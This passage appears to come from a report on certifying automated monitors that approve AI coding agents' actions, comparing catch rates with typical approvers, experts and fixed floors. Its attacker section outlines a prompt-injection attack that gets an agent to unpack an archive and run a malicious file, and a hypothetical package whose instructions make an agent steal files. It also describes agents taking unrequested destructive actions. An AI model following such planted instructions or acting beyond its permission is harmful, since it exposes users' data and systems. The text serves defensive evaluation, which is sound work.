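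The example's 98% floor requires a fiftyfold reduction, from 100 dangerous actions to 2. This is in level 1 and exceeds the credit for an ordinary alarm response. The candidate check reduces the danger about ninefold, just short of one credit. The attentive expert's 95 catches amount to a twentyfold reduction, but a plant would not normally credit a person with that much, however well they did in a test.

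Engineers give even less credit where operators work under poor conditions. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* calls a tenfold credit inappropriate if operators face nuisance alarms and floods of alarms without response procedures. For a system nobody has shown to perform acceptably, it recommends assuming a failure probability of at least 0.5. A stream of permission prompts in which nearly every request is harmless closely resembles such a system. The typical approver in the example fails 86% of the time, so even a failure probability of 0.5 would overstate that approver's reliability.

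Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) lists several conditions a safeguard must meet to earn any credit. The safeguard must be independent of the other safeguards and of the problem's cause, able to stop the problem, properly maintained, and proven to achieve its claimed failure rate. Some companies give human responses no credit, partly because error rates at a particular site are hard to measure.

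Independence is a hard condition to meet for an automated check built on a language model. If the model proposing an action and the model reviewing it misread an instruction in the same way, the check will fail when it is needed. An attacker can also search for wording that fools a classifier every time, whereas a valve fails through wear. Catching 99% of test cases is therefore not enough to qualify a check for a safety integrity level, but the practice of deriving the requirement first and then demanding proof is still useful here.

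### Recall figures without a pass mark

OpenAI's evaluation of Auto-review, the agent that approves or denies Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, contains several catch rates that a certifier could compare with a floor. Trębacz and colleagues published them in April 2026 under the name recall:

| Test | What counts as a catch | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | Auto-review denies the action | 90.3% |
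| Synthetic prompt injections (planted instructions), three kinds of attack | Auto-review denies the action | 99.3% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | Auto-review would reject any action in the session | 96.1% |

Auto-review approved 99.1% of real internal requests. OpenAI judged that the results gave it "enough confidence" to deploy the system internally, but it published neither a minimum that Auto-review had to reach nor a catch rate for people on the same cases. Readers therefore can't tell whether 90.3% was well above a required minimum, barely above it, or never compared with one.

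The 99.3% catch rate covers attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included every category, such as destructive deletions and tampering with data, the catch rate dropped to 90.2%. They say that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with Auto-review. If so, the reference standard was wrong about those cases and the true catch rate is higher. But the developer is then changing the correct labels after seeing its own system's decisions. An independent panel should make those corrections instead.

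In the MonitoringBench figure, a session counts as caught if Auto-review would reject any one of its actions, even if it allows another dangerous one. So the figure can't be compared with a limit on the number of dangerous actions that get through.

A certifier can use the other two figures for a conditional judgement. Auto-review would meet the example's 98% floor on the three kinds of attack but not on overeager actions. If an organisation faced only these dangers, attacks would have to make up at least 86% of them for the combined catch rate to reach 98%. Most organisations don't know that proportion, and they can't learn it from synthetic cases. OpenAI also doesn't report how many cases it used, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval.

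The approval rate comes from requests that users had already approved. Some of the 0.9% that Auto-review refused were probably false alarms, and others may have been dangers that users had missed. If experts had examined those refusals, OpenAI could have begun to compare Auto-review with humans.

The figures also apply only to the requests that Auto-review sees. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without review. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, warns that the system can make mistakes in adversarial or unusual contexts and is not a guarantee of security. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands. The evaluation is good evidence that Auto-review stops many dangerous requests, and OpenAI can use the same tests to check whether a new version is worse. But the evaluation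 isn't enough to certify that the remaining risk is acceptable or that Auto-review is safer than the users it replaces.

### Objections to a fixed floor

A floor can be arbitrary. The FDA has cleared devices for the same disease after trials with noticeably different targets, and the first target depended partly on how many people a company expected to enrol. Panels of experts don't always set better floors. Abramoff and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of paediatricians wanted a strep throat test to catch at least 95% of cases, which no feasible test could do.

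Setting the floor from a harm budget still requires judgement, but people can see the assumptions and dispute them. Someone who thinks 98% is too strict has to argue that the organisation can bear more than 2 misses a month, or that fewer than 100 dangerous actions arrive each month. A floor is much harder to defend when its only support is that somebody used the same number before. The other baselines also require judgement, such as the choice between the mean and the median of seven engineers.

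More seriously, a floor can block a check that would reduce harm. If the organisation in the example rejected the candidate for failing the 98% floor and kept its typical approvers, it would let through an extra 75 dangerous actions a month.

The 2024 eye-screening trial shows how this could happen in medicine. It tested a successor to IDx-DR that used a cheaper handheld camera, and the floor for sensitivity was again 75%. The new system caught 79.6% of diseased eyes, with a lower confidence bound of 75.1%, so it passed by a tenth of a percentage point. Expert readers given the same images caught only 67.2%. With slightly worse luck, the device would have failed despite outperforming the specialists. Although it is less sensitive than the original, Abràmoff and colleagues calculate that it would find more patients overall if just 7% more people got screened.

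The same trade-off applies to approvals. Suppose a stricter check meets the 98% floor but interrupts people so often that they switch it off in some sessions, and a quarter of the 100 dangerous actions occur in those sessions. The stricter check would stop 73 or 74 of the 100, fewer than the candidate check would stop if everybody left it on.

But this objection shows only that failing the floor is a poor reason to keep something worse. Failing still correctly indicates that the organisation will suffer more harm than it decided it could bear, whether or not it installs the check. The organisation can respond by reducing the number of dangerous actions that reach the check. Removing the agent's access to live databases or keeping passwords out of its reach could bring the number down to 18 a month, at which the candidate would pass. Better backups would also help by making some irreversible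 harm reversible.

Finally, a check can meet a floor because the cases are easy, and the choice of reference standard alone can make them easier. In the 2024 trial, the new system's catch rate was 79.6% when the readers who set the standard had wide, high-quality images, and 97.3% when they had only the same limited images as the system. The system's answers were identical in both comparisons. With the limited images, the readers couldn't see some of the disease the system had missed, so those eyes no longer counted as misses.

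An organisation can guard against this by specifying the test along with the floor. A floor of "at least 98%" means little without the kinds of danger tested, their proportions, the reference standard and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. Separate floors for disguised and obvious dangers also help, because a check that misses hidden scripts then can't pass by blocking hundreds of commands that plainly delete everything. Someone other than the developer should choose the cases, and the developer shouldn't see them until after the test.

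## Deciding which baseline the check must beat

The candidate check lets through 75 fewer dangerous actions a month than the typical approver, but 6 more than the expert and 9 more than the floor allows. A certifier can't determine through more testing which of these results should decide certification. Comparing the check with typical approvers shows whether installing it would reduce harm, comparing it with experts shows whether it meets the standard of care outsiders could reasonably expect, and comparing it with the floor shows whether the organisation can bear the remaining harm.

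### What happens if the certifier says no

The best argument for using the typical approver as the baseline is that this person will keep doing the reviews if the certifier refuses the check. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a policy research institute, made the same argument about self-driving cars in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). They modelled 500 possible futures for American roads. In one, people can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, take 40 years to reach 80% of all miles travelled, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

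In every future Kalra and Groves modelled, introducing self-driving cars early saved more lives over the long term. This isn't very surprising, because a car that starts out safer than the driver it replaces and then keeps improving will save lives for as long as people use it. They also expected the cars to improve faster the more they drove. (Kalra's husband ran a self-driving company at the time, which RAND discloses, and RAND says he had no influence on the work.) Even so, Kalra didn't want regulators to approve every car that beats the average driver. One bad crash could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry, so she said the right answer was "probably somewhere in between".

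Suppose, in the invented example, that a supplier promises a check that will meet the 98% floor in a year. If the organisation waits and keeps its typical approvers, it lets through 900 more dangerous actions that year than it would with the candidate. The better check would then let through 9 fewer a month than the candidate. Even if installing the candidate now meant never getting the better check, the better check would need 100 months to make up for the year of waiting. If attentive experts do the reviewing now, waiting a year instead prevents 72 misses compared with installing the candidate.

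Some evidence from real use suggests that auto mode reduces harm. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. The model found harm that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, and these percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manually approved ones, such harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode across all sessions.

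A more basic weakness of the argument from the real alternative is that the standard falls as human review gets worse. Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. An organisation that wears its approvers down that far could improve on them with a check that catches 6%, but it would be absurd to call that check safe.

### What outsiders can expect

The check might allow a command that sends a customer's records to a stranger, even though any careful engineer would have stopped it. The customer never agreed to careless review, and wouldn't be reassured to hear that the previous approvers would have missed the command too.

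Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* that courts treat a self-driving car's software as a "Computer Driver". A court could find the software negligent whenever it took less care than an attentive and unimpaired person would have taken in similar circumstances. Under such a rule, a good average record would not excuse a careless act. In the example, the expert misses only 5 dangerous actions a month, so the expert would have stopped at least 6 of the 11 that the candidate lets through, and an injured customer would ask about those 6.

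Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add that total harm can fall while some people become worse off. Suppose 5 of the 100 dangerous actions would leak customer data, and approvers now catch 3 of the 5 because an upload to an outside address looks alarming. A different check catches 88 of the 100 but only 1 of those 5. Total misses fall from 86 to 12, but leaks rise from 2 to 4. The organisation has reduced its own losses while exposing its customers to more leaks, which a single catch rate would not show. Koopman and Widen therefore want a vehicle to meet several criteria, including lower overall risk, limits on shifting risk to vulnerable groups, and no negligent driving.

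A certificate will probably also lead people to assume that the check does its job competently. For similar reasons, driving regulators have chosen a careful driver rather than an average one as their baseline.

Requiring the check to meet the expert's standard can hurt the customers that standard is supposed to protect. Of 5 customer-data leaks a month, the candidate lets through 1, while approvers who catch 14% would let through about 4. Refusing the check helps customers only if the organisation then hires careful reviewers or stops agents from accessing customer data. The duty of care is an argument against letting the agent act under poor supervision, whether by a person or an automated check. If the organisation is going to let the agent act anyway, the duty gives no reason to prefer the supervisor that misses more leaks.

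### Why the floor shouldn't depend on current practice

The main reason to have a fixed floor is that it doesn't change when approvers get tired or when a quarter of sessions start with prompts switched off. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute claims, such as "this system is acceptably safe", from marginal ones, such as "this system is no worse than what it replaces". It points out that the humans or older systems used for comparison in marginal claims often never had to pass a certification themselves. Showing that a check beats an untested approver therefore doesn't establish that either is good enough.

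A floor is also the only one of these standards that becomes stricter as the organisation uses its agents more. If the number of dangerous actions doubles, a check that still outperforms the human approvers by the same proportion lets through twice as much harm.

If the example's floor were the only standard, though, the experts would fail it too, and the organisation would have to make the agent less dangerous or stop using it. That may be right for irreversible harm, but it is far too strict for deleted branches that a colleague can restore in minutes.

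### Whoever writes the prompt also sets the human score

A company that sells both the permission prompt and the check that replaces it has an incentive to make the prompt less informative. When people get less information, they miss more dangers, so the check looks better by comparison, even if nobody intended that result.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues, published in November 2026, shows how much the prompt can matter. Each volunteer judged requests through one of the four prompts and also answered questions about what each request would do. The last column adds a hypothetical check that catches 60% of the same unsafe requests.

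| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests caught | Questions answered correctly | Median time | Check that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 57% | 16.3 seconds | Passes |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 68% | 23.4 seconds | Passes |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 68% | 77% | 38.6 seconds | Fails |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 76% | 82% | 33.2 seconds | Fails |

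So the same check could pass or fail depending on a screen that somebody else designed. Most of the gain came from giving people more information. The gain from the last change, from the log to the spelled-out effect, could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference in unsafe approvals ran from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 more. That change made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with each prompt.

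The objection matters most when people and software have similar catch rates. A check that caught 89% of these requests would beat approvers under all four prompts. A better prompt may also do little for approvers who don't read prompts.

Certifiers can answer the objection by testing people with two prompts, the current one and an improved one written by someone who doesn't work for the supplier. If the check beats both groups, the prompt's design no longer affects the verdict. If it beats only the group with the current prompt, the new prompt is a cheap way to improve human review, and the organisation should probably try it before replacing anyone.

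### The best human process for the same money

A fifth candidate for the baseline is therefore how well people would review if the organisation spent the same money as sensibly as possible, rather than how well they review now. Against this baseline, a supplier couldn't pass just because the present process is badly designed.

By a rough calculation from Hossain and colleagues' decision times, reviewing the example's 200,000 monthly requests with the short prompt would take about 906 hours, at 16.3 seconds each. With the most informative prompt, approvers could review only 49% of the requests in the same time. If they reviewed a random 49% and let the rest through, they would catch about 37% of the dangerous actions, compared with 45% if they reviewed everything with the short prompt. To match that 45%, somebody would have to select the requests for slower review so that they included at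 least 59% of the dangerous actions.

A filter could choose which actions the experts review. In Anthropic's March test, auto mode's fast filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. On the invented workload, it would send people about 17,000 actions a month, which attentive experts would need roughly 570 hours to review at two minutes each. If they caught 95% of the dangerous actions they saw, the organisation would stop about 89 of every 100 dangerous actions, matching the candidate check in fewer hours than the quick approvals took. The 95% catch rate is generous, because only about one flagged action in 180 would be dangerous, and people tend to miss rare targets.

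"The same money" can refer to very different budgets. Approvers who click after three seconds spend only about 170 hours on 200,000 requests, which is enough time for about 5,000 careful two-minute reviews. An organisation that has let its reviewing decay would therefore again face an easy standard. If the budget is what the automated check costs, the standard may be easier still, since $2,000 a month buys 600 careful reviews from an engineer who costs $100 an hour. A fairer budget is the review time that the organisation's own policy implies. If a company promises its customers human review of every action, that presumably implies more than three seconds per action.

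Nobody has measured such a process for agent approvals, so using it as a pass mark would be premature. It is still worth raising with a supplier whose check only narrowly beats current practice.

### What the law asks

The most relevant EU rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A coding agent that edits an ordinary company's software usually wouldn't count as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it.

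Article 14 sets no catch rate or human baseline. On a plain reading, it also doesn't require a person to approve every action, so an organisation could use an automated check as long as people can still monitor, override and stop the system. But showing that the check beats distracted approvers would not satisfy the article if nobody could oversee the system effectively afterwards.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. This is close to an attentive-expert standard, but it sets no minimum share of errors that the reviewers must catch. Two people who each caught 14% of errors would together catch only 26%, even if their misses were unrelated.

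These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date for the Annex III uses as 2 August 2026.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the awareness requirement is enough. They argue that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The experiments on warnings and training support their doubt, since people who knew that a machine could fail still followed it.

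Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to provide oversight that the evidence suggests they can't reliably provide. Worse, he argues, requiring oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. For example, in the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. When an algorithm causes harm, the blame tends to fall on the person overseeing it instead of on the agency or the supplier. Green would require agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence for public review.

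His argument counts against keeping typical approvers just to have a human in the process. An organisation that rejects the candidate check and goes back to prompts still has somebody to blame, but it loses most of the protection. The argument also counts against certifying a check only as "better than human approval". If the human approval never worked, that comparison makes the check seem better than it has been shown to be.

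### A decision table

No single baseline suits every action, so the certifier should ask four questions about each kind of action. The answers determine which standards apply, and the check must meet all of them.

| Question | Answer | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Can somebody undo the harm? | Yes, quickly and cheaply | Typical approver |
| | No | Fixed floor for that kind of harm |
| Who bears the harm? | The organisation that chose the check | Typical approver |
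| | Customers or others who had no say | Attentive expert |
| Who reviews these actions now? | People who mostly click through | Typical approver |
| | Specialists who read each request | Attentive expert |
| | Nobody | Fixed floor |
| Is anyone likely to attack the agent? | No | Nothing extra |
| | Yes | Fixed floor on attacks designed to beat this check |

Where nobody reviews now, almost any check is an improvement, so the organisation can switch one on without waiting for a certificate. The check should still be certified only if it meets the floor.

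Attackers need their own row because we learn little about them by comparing the check with people. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack its three newest models through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published that result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who puts its success rate at 80%. The attack tricks the agent into unpacking an archive and then running standard code, which loads a malicious file from the archive. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code. The 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and an attacker who finds another that works can reuse it.

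### Combining the standards

When a check has to meet two standards, the stricter one decides. Lee and colleagues describe a pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two people who score bids for government contracts. The team required the new pairing to be no less consistent than two humans, and also set a limit of 5% inconsistency. The pairing scored 2.8% and the humans 3.0%, so it passed both. With humans at 3.0%, any pairing that passed the comparison would also have passed the limit. The limit would have mattered only if the humans had been worse than 5%, which is a good reason to set one before measuring them. (The comparison itself is weak evidence. On 200 invented bids, 0.2 points is less than half a bid, and two reviewers can agree and both be wrong.)

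The certifier could also apply standards one after another, letting the organisation install the candidate check as soon as it beats the typical approver, on condition that the check meets the floor within, say, a year. This captures most of the benefit that Kalra and Groves describe without making a low standard permanent. The condition has to state what happens if the check misses the deadline. Going back to the old prompts would be the worst choice, so the organisation should agree in advance to remove the agent's access to whatever it could damage most.

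To guard against shifting harm onto outsiders, a third rule requires the check to do at least as well as current approvers on every kind of harm and in total. The check that doubled leaks of customer data would fail this rule, no matter how many branch deletions it prevented.

### Two cases

A small software company uses agents to edit its website's code. The usual accident is a deleted branch or a broken build, which a colleague can fix within an hour. The company bears the loss, its developers click through prompts, and the agents read only the company's own files. Each answer either supports using the typical approver as the baseline or adds no further requirement, and the candidate check passes easily.

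The certifier's answer to the fourth question, about attackers, is the most likely to change. It will have to change once the company's agents start installing packages from strangers. Willison imagines such a package, whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a data-stealing tool before it runs the tests. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

A payroll company is a much harder case. Its agents run commands on a live database of other firms' employees, and they read emails from outside. Two database engineers now study every command. A leak can't be undone and harms people who have never heard of the agent, so the check has to match the attentive expert and meet both floors.

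Suppose 5 dangerous actions a month could leak data, or 300 in five years, and the company can tolerate one leak in that time. The candidate check, which catches 4 in 5 of them, would let through 60. The engineers, who catch 95%, would let through 15. The check can't replace them, but it could work alongside them. If either could block an action, and their misses were unrelated, 3 leaks would get through. To get down to one, the company would also have to cut dangerous actions by two thirds, perhaps by giving most of its agents read-only access to a copy of the database with the names removed.

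### Where careful certifiers would still differ

A common and uncomfortable case falls between these. An online shop's agents handle customer records, and its staff approve the prompts without reading them. The candidate check would cut leaks from about 4 a month to 1, but it would fail the table's standards for irreversible harm to outsiders.

One certifier would let the shop install the check, because refusing means about three more leaks every month. Another would refuse and tell the shop to keep its agents away from customer records. They disagree mainly about what the shop would do after a refusal. Refusing protects customers better if the shop would really remove the agents' access, but approving the check protects them better if the shop would carry on with the prompts.

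The shop could also install the check without a certificate, or with one that states only that it "catches more than this shop's present approvers". That wording would be accurate, and either option would let the shop use the check without promising that it is competent. A certifier who takes Green's critique seriously may still object that customers will read only the word "certified".

Certifiers will also disagree about attackers. Some would accept a check that meets a high minimum catch rate on attack tests, provided that someone keeps inventing new attacks. Willison responds to persistent attackers by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A certifier who shares that view would not accept any catch rate as a reason to give an agent access to a payroll database.

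## Testing the claim with margins, sample sizes and false alarms

Once the certifier has chosen a standard, they have to turn it into a claim that a test could prove wrong. "As good as an expert" isn't one yet, because it leaves open how far behind the expert the check may fall. The typical approver, the attentive expert and the fixed floor usually lead to three different claims:

| Claim | What the test must rule out | The check passes if |
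|---|---|---|
| Superiority to the typical approver | The check catches no more than the approver | The whole 95% interval for the difference (check minus approver) lies above 0 |
| Non-inferiority to the expert, within 2 points | The check catches at least 2 points fewer than the expert | The whole interval for the difference (check minus expert) lies above −2 points |
| Fixed target of 98% | The check catches 98% or less | The whole interval for the check's own catch rate lies above 98% |

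The middle column shows the null hypothesis, which the certifier assumes is true until the data rule it out. Only the lower end of the interval determines whether a check passes, so a check whose true performance is exactly at the threshold has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck.

Suppose the candidate check, the typical approvers and the experts each review 100 dangerous actions. The check catches 89, the approvers catch 14 and the experts catch 95. The check's catch rate is 75 percentage points higher than the approvers', with an interval from 66 to 84, so it is clearly superior to them. But the interval for its own catch rate is 81% to 94%, so it clearly misses the 98% target.

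The comparison with the experts is less clear. The check is 6 points behind, with an interval from 13.5 points behind to 1.5 ahead. A supplier could truthfully report "no significant difference from experts", but the check might still let through 13 more dangerous actions in every 100 than the experts do. A smaller test is more likely to find no significant difference, so that finding can't count in the check's favour.

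### Justifying the margin

The non-inferiority margin is the largest shortfall against a baseline that the certifier agrees in advance to tolerate. Medical regulators have given it a lot of thought because, when a good treatment exists, researchers often can't ethically give patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the existing one.

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets the margin in two steps. The outer limit, M1, is the whole benefit of the existing drug over no treatment, since a new drug that falls short by that much may do nothing at all. Researchers normally use a smaller margin, M2, which is the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept.

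The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, an existing drug, streptokinase, had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The lower end of the interval was 2.1 points, so M1 was 2.1. The FDA wanted any new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of that size, and the FDA approved the drug.

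The typical approver catches 14 dangerous actions in 100, so M1 is at most 14 points. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 points among trials that compared proportions. If a certifier used that margin, a check that catches 7 dangerous actions in 100, half as many as the approver, could count as no worse.

Keeping half of the benefit makes even less sense for the expert baseline. M1 would be 95 points, so a check that caught only 48 of 100 dangerous actions could pass. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a treatment's large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable, so researchers have to explain what the loss would mean for patients.

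In the invented example, each percentage point of margin allows one more missed dangerous action a month. A margin of 2 points would therefore allow 7 misses where the expert has 5, and the organisation should be willing to defend the 2 extra misses to whoever would bear the harm. They are easier to defend if they result in deleted branches than if they result in leaks. The FDA likewise expects a stricter margin where failure is irreversible.

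The regulators differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows one if the new drug has, for example, fewer serious side effects. EMA doesn't accept assumed advantages when researchers plan the trial, but weighs them afterwards if the trial demonstrated them. EMA's rule suits approvals better because nearly every automated check is faster and less annoying than a prompt, so under the FDA's rule convenience could justify widening almost any margin.

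*Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should equal the smallest improvement worth having. In its draft, EMA expects the margin to be smaller than that. Under either rule, a supplier who advertises a 2-point lead over a rival can't also call a 2-point shortfall negligible.

EMA also objects to choosing a margin just because a trial of affordable size could meet it. If the organisation can't afford a big enough test, the certifier should state in the certificate that non-inferiority has not been shown. EMA also rarely accepts a switch from a superiority claim to a non-inferiority claim after the trial has started, so the certifier should write down the claim and the margin before anyone runs the check. The margin should always be set relative to the expert, not the last approved version, because small losses can add up over successive approvals.

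### When a poor test helps the check

Sloppy work usually makes superiority harder to show, but it can make non-inferiority easier to show, because errors tend to make the two sides' results look more alike. American drug regulations have warned since 1985 that similar results can mean "that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective".

Easy cases have the same effect. If the check is 6 points behind the expert on difficult actions, and two thirds of the test consists of commands that both always catch, the overall gap is only 2 points.

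When researchers doubt that a trial could detect a real difference, the EMA suggests adding a placebo group if that is ethical. A certifier can similarly run a deliberately crude check, such as a list of forbidden words, on the same actions. If the word list also scores within the margin of the expert, the test is too easy to support certification.

### How many cases a floor needs

If a check's true catch rate were exactly 98%, it would catch every one of n dangerous actions with probability 0.98 to the power n. That probability first drops below 5% at n = 149, so a check with no misses in 149 cases supports the 98% floor at 95% confidence. A certifier who wants the 2.5% risk used in the opening table needs 183 cases with no misses.

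If the plan allows one miss, the test needs 236 cases. Longer tests are also kinder to good checks:

| Misses allowed | Dangerous cases needed | Chance that a check with a true rate of 99.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% |
| 3 | 386 | 87% |

The certifier has to pick a row before the test begins. Suppose a supplier plans 149 cases, sees one miss and asks to add another 87. A check with a true rate of exactly 98% would then pass, either at 149 cases or at 236, about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Another extension, to 313 cases, would raise this to about 9%.

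When there are more misses, the certifier can use the Wilson interval, which stays sensible for small samples and extreme rates. For auto mode's 9 misses among 52 overeager actions, the miss rate p is 0.173, n is 52 and z, the multiplier for 95% confidence, is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = (0.210 ± 0.109) ÷ 1.074

The miss rate is therefore between 9.4% and 29.7%, which puts the catch rate between about 70% and 91%. This small test is enough to show that auto mode fell short of 98% on actions like these. It could not have shown that auto mode met 98%, because even a perfect score on 52 cases supports a floor of only about 94%.

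### How many cases a comparison needs

Comparing the check with an expert takes many more cases, since both catch rates are uncertain. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a standard formula for the number of cases on each side, or arm, when the two arms review separate sets:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (E(1 − E) + C(1 − C)) ÷ (C − E + margin)²

E and C are the true catch rates of the expert and the check. The 1.96 limits the risk of passing an inferior check to 2.5%, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of passing a check that is good enough to pass. If both catch 95% and the margin is 2 points, n is 7.85 × 0.095 ÷ 0.0004, or roughly 1,860 dangerous actions per arm. At two minutes per action, the expert would need 62 hours to review the dangerous actions alone.

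A 5-point margin needs only about 300 per arm, while a 1-point margin needs about 7,460. The check's true catch rate matters just as much. With the 2-point margin and an expert at 95%:

| True catch rate of the check | Dangerous cases per arm |
|---|---|
| 96% | About 750 |
| 95% | About 1,860 |
| 94% | About 8,160 |
| 89% | No number is enough |

The candidate check is in the last row. If its true catch rate is 89%, it is outside the margin, and a larger test would only make that clearer.

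These figures are approximate because the formula works poorly for rates near 0% or 100%. For two treatments with 90% success rates, a 5-point margin and a 5% risk, the formula gives 445 per arm. *artbin*, a sample-size program that uses a more careful method, gives 457.

### Testing both on the same cases

If the check and the expert review the same actions, the certifier can study the ones on which they disagreed. Suppose the results for the 100 dangerous actions look like this:

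| | Expert caught | Expert missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check caught | 88 | 1 | 89 |
| Check missed | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

McNemar's test compares the check and the expert using only the discordant cases, which one caught and the other missed, because the 88 shared catches and 4 shared misses don't show which is better. The test statistic is the difference between the two discordant counts divided by the square root of their sum, here (7 − 1) ÷ √8, or 2.1. If the check and the expert were equally good, each discordant case would be equally likely to favour either one, and a statistic beyond about 2 would be unusual. For the 800 and 6 discordant cases that Anthropic reported for auto mode and its testers, the statistic is 28.

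With so few discordant cases, the version of the test matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) works through a medical example with the same split of 7 and 1. The basic test gives a p-value of 0.034, and the exact test gives 0.070. The exact test is so conservative that it often misses real differences, so Fagerland and colleagues recommend the basic test or a compromise called the mid-p test, which gives 0.039. A certifier who chose the version after seeing the results could report the difference as significant or not, so this choice also belongs in the plan.

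McNemar's test is for detecting a difference between the two sides, so a result that isn't significant doesn't establish non-inferiority. To establish that, the certifier needs an interval for the paired difference. Here the interval puts the check between 0.6 and 11.4 points behind the expert. With separate sets of cases, the same totals weren't enough to tell whether the check was worse.

Pairing also reduces the work. If the expert and the check each miss 5% and share half of those misses, the test needs about 980 actions that both review to show non-inferiority within 2 points. Without pairing, it needs two separate sets of about 1,860 each. If their misses are unrelated, the paired test also needs about 1,860 actions, but the certifier still prepares only one set.

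### Cases that come in clusters

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. But a test writer may turn one idea into ten cases by changing the file names, and a check that catches one will probably catch the rest. The same problem arises when several requests go to one user, who may approve them all.

Statisticians account for clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and r is how similar outcomes are within a cluster, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would provide the same amount of information.

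Suppose 150 dangerous cases come from 15 templates, with ten cases each, and r, the correlation between outcomes from the same template, is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 150 cases provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. A check that catches them all supports a floor of roughly 90%, compared with 98% if all 150 were independent. If cases from one template always have the same outcome, the test is equivalent to 15 independent cases and supports a floor of only 82%. r can't be estimated from a perfect score because the outcomes don't vary, so a cautious certifier would count templates instead of cases.

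The 253 actions that Ji and colleagues studied came from 128 prompts in four families of tasks. With about two actions per prompt and an r of 0.5, they would be worth about 170 independent actions, and fewer if prompts in the same family also produced similar results.

Auto mode's lead over the testers would probably survive even severe clustering. If the 1,053 cases had used only ten commands, and every case with the same command had had the same outcome, the McNemar statistic would fall from 28 to just under 3. The certifier can reduce such corrections by writing more templates, since extra variants of existing templates add little information.

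### Catch rates and false alarms together

Suppose two reviewers handle the example's monthly workload. Reviewer A blocks nearly everything, while Reviewer B is selective.

| | Dangerous actions caught, out of 100 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 199,900 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 99 | 179,910 | 90% |
| Reviewer B | 90 | 3,998 | 2% |

A has the better catch rate but is barely better than chance at telling which actions to block. If B also blocked, at random, 90% of the actions it now lets through, its catch rate would rise to 99%, the same as A's, and its false-alarm rate would rise to 90%.

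If A and B had both rated how dangerous each action looked, the certifier could also compare them at B's false-alarm rate by finding the threshold at which A blocks only 2% of harmless actions. If impressions are normally distributed, as in the earlier examples, A would then catch about 16% of the dangerous actions, compared with 90% for B.

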